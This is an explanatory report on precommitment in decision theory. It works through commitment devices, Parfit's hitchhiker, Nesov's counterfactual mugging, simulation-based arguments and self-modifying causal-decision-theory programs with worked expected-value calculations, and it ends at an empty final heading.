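# Precommitment in decision theory: can an agent without a commitment device act as if it had precommitted?

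## What a commitment device does and why an agent may want one

Precommitment means fixing in advance what one will do when a choice arises. Someone who hands the car keys to a friend before the first drink has precommitted, and so has a builder who signs a contract with a penalty for late delivery. Precommitment matters in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will come of its acts, because in some problems an agent fares well or badly depending on what it would do in a later situation. In these problems, an agent that follows one of the two standard theories of rational choice will bind itself in advance if it can. If it missed the chance, it will refuse, once the situation arrives, to do what it would have bound itself to do. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect in the theories or bad luck for the agent, and about what an agent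 that cannot bind itself can do instead.

### Choosing by expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. In the problems below, dollar amounts serve as utilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if the agent performs the act.

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, if act) × U(outcome)

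The two standard theories share this formula but differ in what "if act" means. In evidential decision theory (EDT), it means ordinary conditional probability, so the agent considers how likely the outcome is, given the news that it performs the act. In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent supposes that an intervention from outside sets the act. Only the act's effects may then change, and everything else stays as it was, including facts that are merely correlated with acts of that sort.

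EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which proposes a rival to both theories, sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%. An agent that follows EDT treats taking one box as evidence that the box is full, so it values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. It therefore takes one box. An agent that follows CDT reasons that its choice cannot change what is already in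 the opaque box. It therefore assigns the same chance of a full box to either choice, and expects exactly $1,000 more from taking both. It takes both boxes and usually gets only $1,000, because the predictor has usually forecast this choice and left the opaque box empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent eagerly accepts a contract to take only one box if it is offered before the predictor makes its forecast. Signing the contract causally affects the forecast, whereas the later choice of boxes does not. After the forecast, the same contract is worth nothing to the agent.

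An agent updates on an observation by replacing each probability with the probability given that observation. Possibilities that conflict with the observation drop to zero and play no further part. Both standard kinds of agent update first and then compare acts, and this report calls either kind a "classical agent". A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as "umbrella if it rains, no umbrella if it doesn't". Unlike an act, a policy also covers situations that may never come about. This difference matters in what follows because a predictor can also respond to what the policy prescribes for those situations.

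### Ropes and penalties

A commitment device is anything outside the later choice that removes one of its options or makes that option less attractive. The standard example is Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors into danger, but he knew that once he heard it he would want to steer towards them. So he told his companions to tie him to the mast and to resist his attempts to get free.

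The rope that tied Ulysses to the mast took an option away, but most everyday commitment devices only attach a penalty to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of a workplace retirement scheme with a stiff penalty for early withdrawal. A would-be saver joins it because she knows that each month, left to herself, she will prefer one more small indulgence to saving.

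A bank in the Philippines offered smokers a contract of this kind, and Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) measured the results in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. A smoker opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and for six months could pay money in but not take it out. The smoker then took a urine test for traces of nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, and the bank gave the others' deposits to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed up. Even so, in surprise tests after a year, the smokers randomly chosen to receive the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which between 9% and 15% had quit.

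Still, 66% of the people who signed failed to quit. The average client had staked 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and the clients who failed had staked less than the others. People who doubted themselves may have staked less for that reason, so the difference doesn't show that bigger deposits would have helped them. But smoking remained possible throughout, and a penalty that leaves an option open can only make it less attractive.

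The idea entered the theory of choice in the 1950s from two directions. One was the economist Robert Strotz's work on people at odds with their future selves. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955) opens with Ulysses' orders to his crew, then asks whether someone who makes the best plan for spending over the coming years will keep to it when free to reconsider. Strotz's answer is that they generally will not. If the weight a person gives to a pleasure depends on how far off it is, the weights shift as the date approaches, and the division of spending between 1957 and 1958 that looked best in 1956 may no longer look best in 1957. Only a person who discounts the future at a constant rate avoids this problem, because they give the two years the same relative weight in 1957 as they did in 1956.

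Someone who sees such a conflict coming can, in Strotz's terms, "precommit", either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for misbehaving later. The alternative is what he called consistent planning, which means choosing the best of the plans one will actually follow. Strotz himself precommitted by taking his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant forgoing interest he could have used. He was puzzled that people do not precommit more often. He suggested that people who are uncertain about what they will want, or what will be on offer, are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

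The economist Thomas Schelling came to the idea through bargaining. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that it struck him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridges behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this has to plan accordingly.

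Later the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the emblem of the subject and gave the idea a stricter definition. On Elster's account, which Verbeek (2007) describes and criticises in *Rational Self-Commitment*, an agent commits herself by acting now to remove some of her later options without adding any. Binding herself must also be easier than doing the desired thing later unaided. The rope fits this definition exactly. A penalty fits it less well, because the smoker with a deposit can no longer smoke and keep the money but has a new option, which is to smoke and lose it. The broader definition above covers both. Elster also insisted that deciding is not enough and that something must causally change the options. Verbeek objects that this gives a person's decision no weight of its own.

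Strotz and Elster had in mind an agent who guards against a change in what she wants. In Schelling's cases, nobody's wants need to change. The agent binds herself because another party will act on what they expect her to do, and she needs them to expect a particular action. Problems with predictors belong with Schelling's cases.

### The hitchhiker in the desert

The problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't enforce the agreement once they arrive, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left to die is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

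We first consider what each policy is worth to her while she is still in the desert, assuming the driver disbelieves one honest promise in a hundred and believes one false promise in a hundred.

Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Paying is better by $979,010. Most of its remaining expected cost comes from the small chance that the driver misjudges her even though she would pay, and the fare contributes only $990. With these stakes, paying is the better policy once the driver's accuracy passes roughly 50.03%, which is barely better than chance.

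Once she is in the city, she updates on being there and no longer counts death in the desert as a possible outcome. If she follows CDT, she compares the effects of paying, which loses her $1,000, and refusing, which loses her nothing. If she follows EDT, she gets the same two numbers. This may be surprising, because an EDT agent does well in Newcomb's problem. But in that problem the agent can't see inside the box, so taking only that box is evidence that it holds the money. Here she already knows the driver took her to the city, so refusing to pay is no evidence that he left her behind.

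So both kinds of classical agent refuse to pay. A hitchhiker who understands how she makes decisions knows this while she is still in the desert, so she cannot honestly say that she will pay. If she says it anyway, the driver detects the lie 99% of the time and drives off without her.

The dollar figures are meant to cover everything the hitchhiker cares about, including gratitude to the man who saved her life. If she minded breaking her word by more than $1,000, refusing to pay would no longer be the better act in the city, and the problem would vanish. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a version in which gratitude plays no part, which they credit to Gary Drescher. It is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the million, to leave the $1,000 behind. This choice has the same structure as the hitchhiker's,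 and CDT and EDT agents alike take both boxes. An EDT agent would even pay beforehand for a blindfold, because it expects that it would take both boxes if it saw the contents.

Suppose the hitchhiker signs a notarized contract before the driver decides whether to give her a ride. Under the contract, she forfeits $1,500 if she reaches the city and does not pay him.

| | Value as a policy, in the desert | Value as an act, in the city |
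|---|---|---|
| Pay, no contract | −$10,990 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse, no contract | −$990,000 | $0 |
| Pay, with contract | −$10,990 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse, with contract | −$990,015 | −$1,500 |

Without the contract, paying is the better policy when she is in the desert but the worse act once she is in the city. With the contract, paying is better in both places. She still updates and still follows CDT or EDT exactly, because the contract changes only what refusing would cost her. She pays the fare, and the $1,500 never changes hands. Because she can foresee this in the desert, her promise there is honest.

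Any penalty above $1,000 is enough to make her pay the fare once she reaches the city. With a $900 penalty, she would refuse and take the loss, and the driver would again catch her lying, leaving her at −$990,009, slightly worse off than with no contract. She signs in the desert, when signing can still influence the driver, so a classical agent of either kind values signing at −$10,990 and not signing at −$990,000, and therefore signs. She would pay up to $979,010 for the chance to sign. If the driver can read the contract, he doesn't need to read her face, so there is no risk of a misjudgement and she loses only the $1,000 fare.

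### Extra options or extra willpower

Why does she need a notary, though? She could make up her mind in the desert to pay, and then pay.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) distinguishes two abilities that are both called binding. The first consists of extra options. In a tree of all the choices an agent may face, with a branch for each act, every choice point gains one further act for each complete plan the agent could follow from there. That act leads to the same outcome as the plan would. An agent that picks one of these binding acts goes directly to the outcome and has no later choice at which it could abandon the plan. The second ability is resolve, the willpower to carry out a plan when the time comes, which adds no branches to the tree.

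Only the binding acts help a classical agent. Meacham argues that willpower, however strong, makes no difference to an agent that obeys its theory at every choice. If the agent's plan agrees with the theory at each step, it would have done the same things without willpower. If the plan departs from the theory at some step, the agent can't carry it out and still obey the theory at every choice.

For the hitchhiker, a resolution to pay is a plan to choose −$1,000 over $0 in the city. A hitchhiker who keeps such a resolution will probably survive, but paying at the cash machine violates both CDT and EDT. She can choose a binding act without violating either theory, because it is one of her options in the desert and the ordinary formula ranks it highest. The notary's contract is slightly weaker than a binding act in Meacham's strict sense, since she still has a real choice in the city, but with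 the contract in place she chooses to pay. Meacham also allows for partial binding, in which an act removes some later options and leaves the rest.

The line between the two abilities is less sharp than this suggests. Meacham concedes that one might hold that an agent with an iron will who settles on a plan has in effect chosen an act that leads directly to the plan's outcome. Forming the resolution would then be a binding act, and willpower would be another commitment device. He leaves the question aside. The answer seems to depend on whether the hitchhiker, standing at the cash machine, could still walk away. If she could, then she faces a choice there, and according to her theory she should keep the money.

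None of this proves that she ought to be a classical agent. Some philosophers hold that it can be rational to stick to a plan one did well to adopt, even when nothing enforces it. Commitment devices are also not always available. Yudkowsky and Soares object that such devices require foresight and can use up resources. A device must also be used in time, since the notary is no help once the driver has gone. Some problems leave no room for a device. In the counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks for $100 because a coin has landed tails. It explains that on heads it would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. An agent who first hears of the arrangement at that moment has had no chance to sign anything. Parfit's hitchhiker is in much the same position, since the driver in the story cannot enforce an agreement.

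## Making a classical agent pay in the counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), unlike in Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent learns the terms only after she has lost a coin toss. A predictor called Omega tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the coin landed tails, so it is asking her for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 after tails. Omega can work out what she would do if asked, even when it doesn't ask. It is also completely honest, and she knows this.

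Nesov excludes the easy reasons for paying. Her choice will affect nothing else, so paying wins her no gratitude or reward. She will never see Omega again. She didn't know about the deal before the toss, so she could not have signed a contract. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics might supply another reason. It holds that every possible outcome of a random quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, so a copy of her might really be collecting $10,000 in one of them. In a postscript, Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin is deterministic, that it lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, and that she doesn't care about the rest.

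Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, had devised a similar problem by 2007, two years before Nesov's post. A comment under the post points to a report of it by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. As Easwaran tells it, a traveller in Ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. She can give the beggar a penny. The god gives her a gold coin if and only if she would have given a penny to a beggar in his place. Meeting the beggar corresponds to tails and meeting the god to heads, so the payoffs have the same structure as Nesov's. Nesov's version is harder because it removes two features of von Korff's, in which the traveller meets someone every day and nothing in the story stops her from learning the rules in advance.

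### What a policy of paying is worth

Before the toss, the two policies have these values:

Pay after tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse after tails: $0

Once she knows that the coin landed tails, a classical agent of either kind compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses, just as the hitchhiker does in the city. An EDT agent can treat paying as evidence that Omega would have rewarded her after heads, but this gives her no reason to pay, because she knows that the coin didn't land heads.

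But a hitchhiker who pays is alive, probably because she is someone who pays. An agent who pays Omega has lost $100 and gained nothing, since the policy of paying would have benefited her only if the coin had landed heads.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Let q be the probability that Omega correctly predicts what she would do after tails, and suppose q is the same for people who would pay and people who would refuse. Let R be the prize and c the payment.

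Pay after tails: 0.5 × qR − 0.5 × c

Refuse after tails: 0.5 × (1 − q)R

The expected value of paying exceeds that of refusing by 0.5 × [(2q − 1)R − c], where q is the predictor's accuracy, R is the prize and c is the cost of paying. With a prize of $10,000 and a cost of $100, paying is better when q exceeds 0.505. At q = 0.505, both policies are worth $2,475. At q = 0.9, paying is worth $4,450 and refusing is worth $500.

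The factor 2q − 1 is how much her own policy changes the chance of a favourable forecast. A high rate of correct forecasts is not enough. If 95% of people would refuse, a predictor that forecasts refusal for everyone is right 95% of the time, but its forecast doesn't depend on her, so a policy of paying earns her nothing. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, also stress that such problems don't require perfect prediction. Their example is an artificial agent whose programmers know it well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

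One commenter on Nesov's post notes that Omega may know in advance how the coin will land, and that the toss could even be a thousand years in the future. The calculation requires only that heads and tails were equally likely as far as the agent could tell. According to a reply, Omega's knowledge of the outcome must also not have influenced whether it offered the deal. If Omega approached people only when it foresaw tails, it would collect $100 from every payer and never give anyone a prize, so a policy of paying would be worth −$100.

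Some commenters defend paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused me the $100." The agent would surely wish she had been someone who pays. Another commenter answers by swapping the amounts, so that Omega offers $100 after heads to those who would give up $10,000 after tails. She would have the same regret after heads, since being a payer would have brought her $100 at no cost. But with a fair coin, that policy has an expected value of −$4,950. Her regret after heads can't show which policy is better, because it leaves out what the policy costs after tails.

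### When the agent would sign a contract

Nesov notes that if the agent had known about the deal beforehand, she could have agreed with a third party to lose $1,000 if she refused Omega's request for the $100. After tails, paying would then cost her $100 and refusing would cost her $1,000, so CDT and EDT would both recommend paying. As in the desert case, she never has to pay the penalty, and any penalty larger than the payment would work.

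Whether a classical agent would sign Nesov's contract depends on when she gets the chance. Nesov doesn't say when Omega makes its forecast, so suppose it does so on Monday, then tosses the coin on Wednesday and announces the result. The agent knows this timetable, and Omega forecasts perfectly. A notary might offer her the contract at any of three times.

| When the notary offers the contract | CDT | EDT |
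|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the prediction | Signs: $4,950 against $0 | Signs: $4,950 against $0 |
| Tuesday, after the prediction but before she knows the toss | Declines: signing has an expected cost of $50 | Signs: $4,950 against $0 |
| Wednesday, after Omega announces tails | Declines: −$100 against $0 | Declines: −$100 against $0 |

Signing on Sunday changes what she will do after tails, which changes what Omega will forecast on Monday. The contract therefore causes her to receive $10,000 if the coin lands heads. Without it, she will refuse to pay after tails, Omega will foresee this, and she will get nothing either way. EDT gives the same two values. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the corresponding advice for Newcomb's problem uncontroversial.

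By Tuesday, the forecast exists and signing can't change it. Let p be the probability she assigns to Omega having forecast that she would pay. Under CDT, signing is worth p × $5,000 − $50 and declining is worth p × $5,000. Signing is $50 worse whatever p is, because its only effect is to add a 50% chance of having to pay $100.

An EDT agent treats her choice to sign or decline as evidence about Monday's forecast. If she signs, she will pay after tails, and Omega, a perfect predictor, will have foreseen both the signature and the payment. If she declines, she will refuse to pay after tails, and Omega will have foreseen that. She therefore values signing at $4,950 and declining at $0. This reasoning requires that she doesn't already know the forecast. If she had read it on Monday evening, signing would give her no new evidence about it, and she would decline for the same reason as the CDT agent.

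Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar deadline for CDT in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, the players are identical copies of a deterministic agent. If someone can change one agent's code after the copying but before it acts, CDT recommends reprogramming it to defect. Soares and Fallenstein accept that recommendation, which makes sense if the change doesn't affect the other copy. The Tuesday contract differs because Omega has already taken into account whether the agent will sign, which is why EDT disagrees with CDT there.

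On Wednesday, signing the contract commits her to losing $100. For an EDT agent, signing is still evidence that Omega predicted she would pay, but that prediction would have mattered only if the coin had landed heads. So both kinds of agent decline the contract, and both refuse if Omega then asks for the money. Nesov's agent is always in this position, because she learns about the deal and the result of the coin flip at the same time.

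One commenter complains that precommitting is possible only before the toss, so Omega rewards a precommitment but asks for a commitment. EDT gives an agent reason to precommit until she learns the result, which is close to the commenter's deadline. CDT's deadline can come much earlier, even before Omega makes its forecast. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) includes an appendix on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor goes by the agent's genes. No commitment she makes after birth can affect the forecast, so CDT never gives her a reason to commit to one-boxing, while EDT still favours it. Similarly, if Omega based its Monday forecast on a brain scan from the previous Friday, a CDT agent would turn the notary away even on Sunday. She must sign before the evidence behind the prediction is complete,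 and the same deadline would apply if she could rewrite her own decision procedure instead.

### Repeated play and reputation

Suppose that, contrary to Nesov's stipulation, Omega comes back and each time expects her to do whatever she did when it last asked. Paying today would then give her a 50% chance of $10,000 in the next round, worth $5,000 on average, whereas refusing would leave her with nothing from that round. Because paying has this effect on her future, a 2% chance of another round is enough to cover the $100, and both CDT and EDT can recommend paying.

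This works less well if Omega ignores her record and correctly forecasts what she will do in each new round. Under CDT, paying today then helps only if it makes her more likely to pay later, perhaps by forming a habit. An EDT agent may have another reason to pay, because paying today can be a sign that she will pay in later rounds. But neither reason applies if everyone knows which round is the last. She will refuse in that round because nothing comes after it, and Omega will foresee this. Paying in the round before therefore can't improve the final forecast, so she will refuse then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

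Korff's traveller meets gods and beggars every day. Easwaran reports Korff's remark that if people could get food only through such meetings, they would see that the generous were doing well, and generosity would spread. This could explain how a population comes to be made up of givers. But it gives the traveller no reason to part with a penny today unless her giving affects what she or others will do later.

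Reputation depends on how other people respond. One commenter under Nesov's post imagines a company selling 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. When two tickets are left and the prize is still unclaimed, the company comes to your house while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys one of them for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and some commenters think you owe him the money.

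Others point out that you will go on living near Bob and would like him to do the same for you again, so repaying him is partly an investment. The story also doesn't make the prize depend on your willingness to repay, since Bob might have handed over the winnings anyway. The sense that you should repay him may therefore come from features that Nesov deliberately removed from the counterfactual mugging.

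Repetition and reputation give the agent a reason to pay, because refusing would lose it future winnings or goodwill. They therefore serve as commitment devices without a signed contract, but they work only if someone later responds to what the agent did.

### Suspecting that one is the simulation

An agent might also have a reason to pay if she is unsure whether she is a simulation. To predict her behaviour, Omega might simulate her in enough detail that the copy thinks as she does, hears the same request and makes the same choice. If the copy can't tell that it is a copy, she can't be sure that she is the original. Several commenters under Nesov's post offered this uncertainty as a reason for paying. Cooper and colleagues trace the idea in Newcomb's problem to several earlier writers, including Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006. If an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks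 she is equally likely to be the original or the copy, CDT values taking one box $499,500 more than taking both (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000).

In the counterfactual mugging, Omega needs a forecast only if the coin lands heads. Suppose that after heads it runs one simulation of the agent, telling the copy that the coin landed tails and asking for $100. After tails, it asks the real agent for $100. Either way, exactly one agent hears the request, so an agent who hears it can think she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person.

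Pay: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse: $0

Paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000 if she is the simulation, and costs her $100 if she is the real agent. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend paying, and both assign it exactly the value the policy had before the toss. With these stakes, they recommend paying as long as her probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 101, or just under 1%.

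The argument also extends to imperfect predictors. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy in Newcomb's problem as one that simulates the agent half the time and otherwise guesses at random. More generally, a predictor that simulates with probability 2q − 1 and otherwise guesses at random is right with probability q. If Omega predicts this way after heads, a CDT agent pays when (2q − 1)R exceeds c, which is the same threshold as in the policy calculation. At 75% accuracy, an agent who hears the request has a one-third chance of being the simulation, and paying is worth about $3,267 more than refusing.

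### Two simulations and one prize

People disagree about the probabilities when different outcomes contain different numbers of agents. "Thirding" assigns probability in proportion to the expected number of agents in each position. "Halfing" keeps heads and tails at one half each and divides each half among the agents in that outcome. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how to assign probabilities when a coin toss determines how many times someone wakes.

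One objection to the simulation argument uses these differing numbers. Suppose paying costs $101, the prize is only $100, and Omega runs two simulations after heads. As a policy, paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50, so someone who played this game repeatedly would slowly lose money. But under thirding, an agent who hears the request has a two-thirds chance of being a simulation, and paying appears to be worth a good deal:

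2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

This calculation counts the whole prize for each simulation, although Omega pays only once. Whether that is a mistake depends on how Omega uses the two results. If Omega picks one simulation at random and bases its decision on what that one does, paying in either simulation raises the chance of the prize by only one half. Paying then has an expected value of 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, or about −$0.33, so a CDT agent correctly refuses.

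If Omega awards the prize only when both simulations pay, the result depends on what she expects her copies to do. If she expects them to refuse, paying can't win the prize and costs her $101 if she is real, so she refuses. If she expects them to pay, refusing as a simulation would lose the whole $100, so the figure of $33 is correct and she pays. Her copies reason the same way, so either expectation would turn out to be correct.

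Cooper and colleagues count a policy as acceptable to CDT if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere has no reason to depart from it at any one point. They draw on a result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. When the agent's policy makes a difference only through exact copies of her, CDT with thirding always accepts the policy that is best in advance, but it may also accept worse ones. For example, when Omega requires both simulations to pay, CDT with thirding accepts both refusing, worth $0, and paying, worth −$0.50. The objection therefore shows that thirding doesn't guarantee a good choice, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

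EDT with thirding does worse. An EDT agent treats her own payment as evidence that all her copies pay, so she calculates the $33 however Omega uses the simulations, and she accepts the losing policy. With halfing she calculates −$0.50 and refuses, but halfing can lead a CDT agent to refuse a winning policy. Suppose the prize is $100, the cost is $60, and Omega bases its decision on one of two simulations, chosen at random. Paying is worth $20 as a policy, but a CDT agent who uses halfing values it at 0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $60 = −$5 and refuses. The simulation argument therefore works only with the right way of assigning probabilities, which depends on the decision theory.

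It also requires the simulated agent to care about the real one, because a simulation that Omega is about to switch off gains nothing for itself from money paid outside the simulation. The simulated agent must also closely resemble the real one, because an agent who notices a detail that the simulation would lack knows she is real. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. Each twin's choice may still depend on the other's reasoning, but neither can mistake herself for the other.

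The agent also loses her reason to pay if she is certain that Omega never tells anyone a falsehood, even a simulation. A simulation run after heads is told that the coin landed tails, which is false, so she can conclude that she isn't one. To have a reason to pay, she has to believe that Omega's honesty covers only what it tells real people.

### Predictors that simulate nobody

Omega may not need a simulation. In Nesov's post, Omega only has to be able to work out what she would do, and it might do so from a psychological profile or by reasoning about how she makes decisions. If she knows Omega predicts her this way, she knows she isn't a simulation, and under CDT she again compares losing $100 with losing nothing.

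Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps she should identify with the prediction even so. They reason that whether something counts as a copy of her might depend only on how it behaves, and an accurate prediction matches her behaviour. On this basis they construct beliefs for a CDT agent without assuming that any simulations exist. The agent gives some probability to being each part of the situation that depends on her policy, with more weight on parts that depend on it more strongly. This is a lot to ask her to believe, because a profile in Omega's files doesn't hear a request or make a choice, so an agent listening to Omega seems to have good evidence that she isn't a profile.

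If she can accept such beliefs, CDT will again permit the policy that is best in advance, provided two conditions hold. The predictor's behaviour must change smoothly with her probability of paying, and when several parts of the situation randomise, they must do so independently. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the predictor's behaviour can jump, no reasonable theory about who or where the agent is will make CDT accept the best policy in every problem. Their guarantee would not cover an Omega that rewarded only people certain to pay and treated a 99% chance of paying as a refusal.

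## Self-modification and the predictions it comes too late for

In the cases so far, a classical agent has paid only with some help, such as a notary, a further round of play, or doubt about whether it was the original. A computer program that can edit its own code can pay without such help by replacing the part of itself that would refuse. The edit is still a commitment device, because it happens before the later choice and removes the option of refusing.

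An intelligent system whose decision rule loses it money has a reason to repair the rule, so Soares and Fallenstein ask whether programmers could leave decision theory to the program. They grant that a program that starts with CDT would repair much of its rule, but argue that one kind of loss would remain however long the program went on improving itself, and that it might even pay to avoid the repair.

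### Editing before the predictor looks

Suppose a program that follows CDT learns that it will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow and that the predictor will read its code before filling the boxes. Tonight it can edit itself so that it will take only the opaque box. As Yudkowsky points out in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, making such a commitment before the predictor's examination directly causes the box to be filled. CDT therefore recommends the edit, just as it recommends signing a contract before the prediction. Once the predictor has read the code, the edit is too late to affect what is in the box, as the contract would be.

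Soares and Fallenstein describe a single edit that covers every later problem, so the program doesn't have to foresee each one. At time t, CDT recommends becoming a program that makes every later choice in the way that would have been best, judging by causal effects as they stood at t. In effect, the program picks a policy at t for all its later choices and then carries it out.

This partly answers the objection that commitment devices require foresight. Nesov's agent couldn't sign a contract about a deal she had never heard of, but a program could have made the general edit last year without having heard of the deal. It didn't know then how the coin would land, and if Omega studies the edited program this year, the edit helps to cause Omega's forecast. From last year's standpoint, a policy of paying after tails has an expected value of $4,950 in any such deal, so the edited program pays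 the $100.

### Old and new predictions

Writers often call this edited program "Son of CDT". *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes how the program acts in Newcomb's problem. It takes one box if Omega fills the boxes after examining the new program, but takes both if Omega instead examined the old program and worked out from it what the new one would be like.

The old program would write this exception into the new code, even though "always take one box" is simpler, because the edit cannot affect a prediction based on evidence gathered before it. According to CDT, taking one box in that case would only give up the $1,000 in the transparent box. The old program would have no reason to include the exception if it were certain that no such predictions existed, but CDT recommends including it if the program thinks there is any chance of one, provided the extra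 code has no drawbacks.

As with the notary's contract, the deadline for the edit depends on when Omega gathers its evidence. If Omega copies the code before the edit and makes its forecast from that copy afterward, the edited program treats the forecast as one made before the edit and takes both boxes.

*Can you control the past?* makes a similar point about two people, Alice and Bob, who arrive at a new decision theory by talking things over. They will take one box if Omega studied them after the talk, but both if it made its prediction before the talk, even if it could foresee how the talk would end.

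According to Arbital, any further programs that Son of CDT writes will draw the line at the same moment. This makes sense given its goals. A successor with a later line would take both boxes in some problems where Omega had studied Son of CDT itself, and would usually find the opaque box empty. A successor with an earlier line would give up $1,000 in problems where, by Son of CDT's calculations, doing so gains nothing.

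### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma to show how CDT's advice changes over time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players are a program and its exact copy, and each cares only about its own score.

At t = 3 and t = 4, each program treats its copy's choice as something it can't affect. If it assigns probability p to the copy cooperating, then cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

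| Time | What happens | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | The program can edit itself | Edit itself to cooperate: 2 against 1 |
| t = 2 | Someone copies the program | No choice to make |
| t = 3 | Each program can edit itself | Leave the code alone: 2p + 1 against 2p |
| t = 4 | The two programs play | Defect, if still following CDT: 2p + 1 against 2p |

An edit at t = 1 affects both players, because the copy will inherit it. The program therefore compares two cooperators with two defectors and chooses to cooperate. If it does not edit itself then, CDT treats an edit at t = 3 as changing only one of the players, because it ignores that two programs running the same code will make the same choice. Defecting is then better by exactly 1 for any value of p. Both programs reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1.

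The edit at t = 1 must add an instruction to cooperate and also replace CDT as the rule for the program's decisions about further edits. If CDT still governed those decisions, each copy would delete the instruction at t = 3 to gain one point.

The program's goal is always to get as many points as possible for itself, whereas Strotz's spender changes his preference between 1957 and 1958 as the dates approach. The program changes which facts it treats as fixed when it considers acting differently. At t = 1 the copy's behaviour still depends on what the program does, but at t = 3 it no longer does. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences combined with its way of working out what would happen. CDT's target drifts over time, and at each moment CDT recommends an edit that stops further drift.

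An EDT program would cooperate at t = 4 without being edited, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. But Soares and Fallenstein say EDT suffers from a similar instability, which they illustrate with "evidential blackmail". A share-trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks it for $100 million if there is no scandal and it would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. The request explains this rule without revealing which case applies.

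After reading the message, an EDT program treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal. It compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million, and pays. Before the message arrives, though, it can work out what each policy costs on average:

Pay if asked: 0.996 × (−$100 million) + 0.004 × (−$150 million) = −$100.2 million

Refuse if asked: 0.004 × (−$150 million) = −$0.6 million

So an EDT program would edit itself to refuse to pay if it could make the edit before reading the message. A CDT program would refuse without an edit, because paying can't affect whether there is a scandal.

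### Blackmail by someone who has read the code

CDT does worse in what Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail. A researcher obtains the source code of a rich trading program and can use it to predict the program perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing the program and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once the virus is released, the program has 24 hours to stop it by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if quite sure that the program will pay.

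If the virus is already out, the program loses $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses. CDT therefore recommends paying. So does EDT, since the program has already seen that the virus is out. The researcher foresees that the program will pay and releases the virus. A program that would refuse never faces the demand and loses nothing.

A CDT program that foresees this will edit itself to refuse to pay before the researcher takes its code. The edit changes the code the researcher will read, so it saves the program $100 million. The edit would be worthwhile even if the researcher were less reliable. If the researcher mistakenly released the virus against one refuser in ten, refusing would cost $15 million on average, while paying would still cost $100 million.

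### When the researcher has the original code

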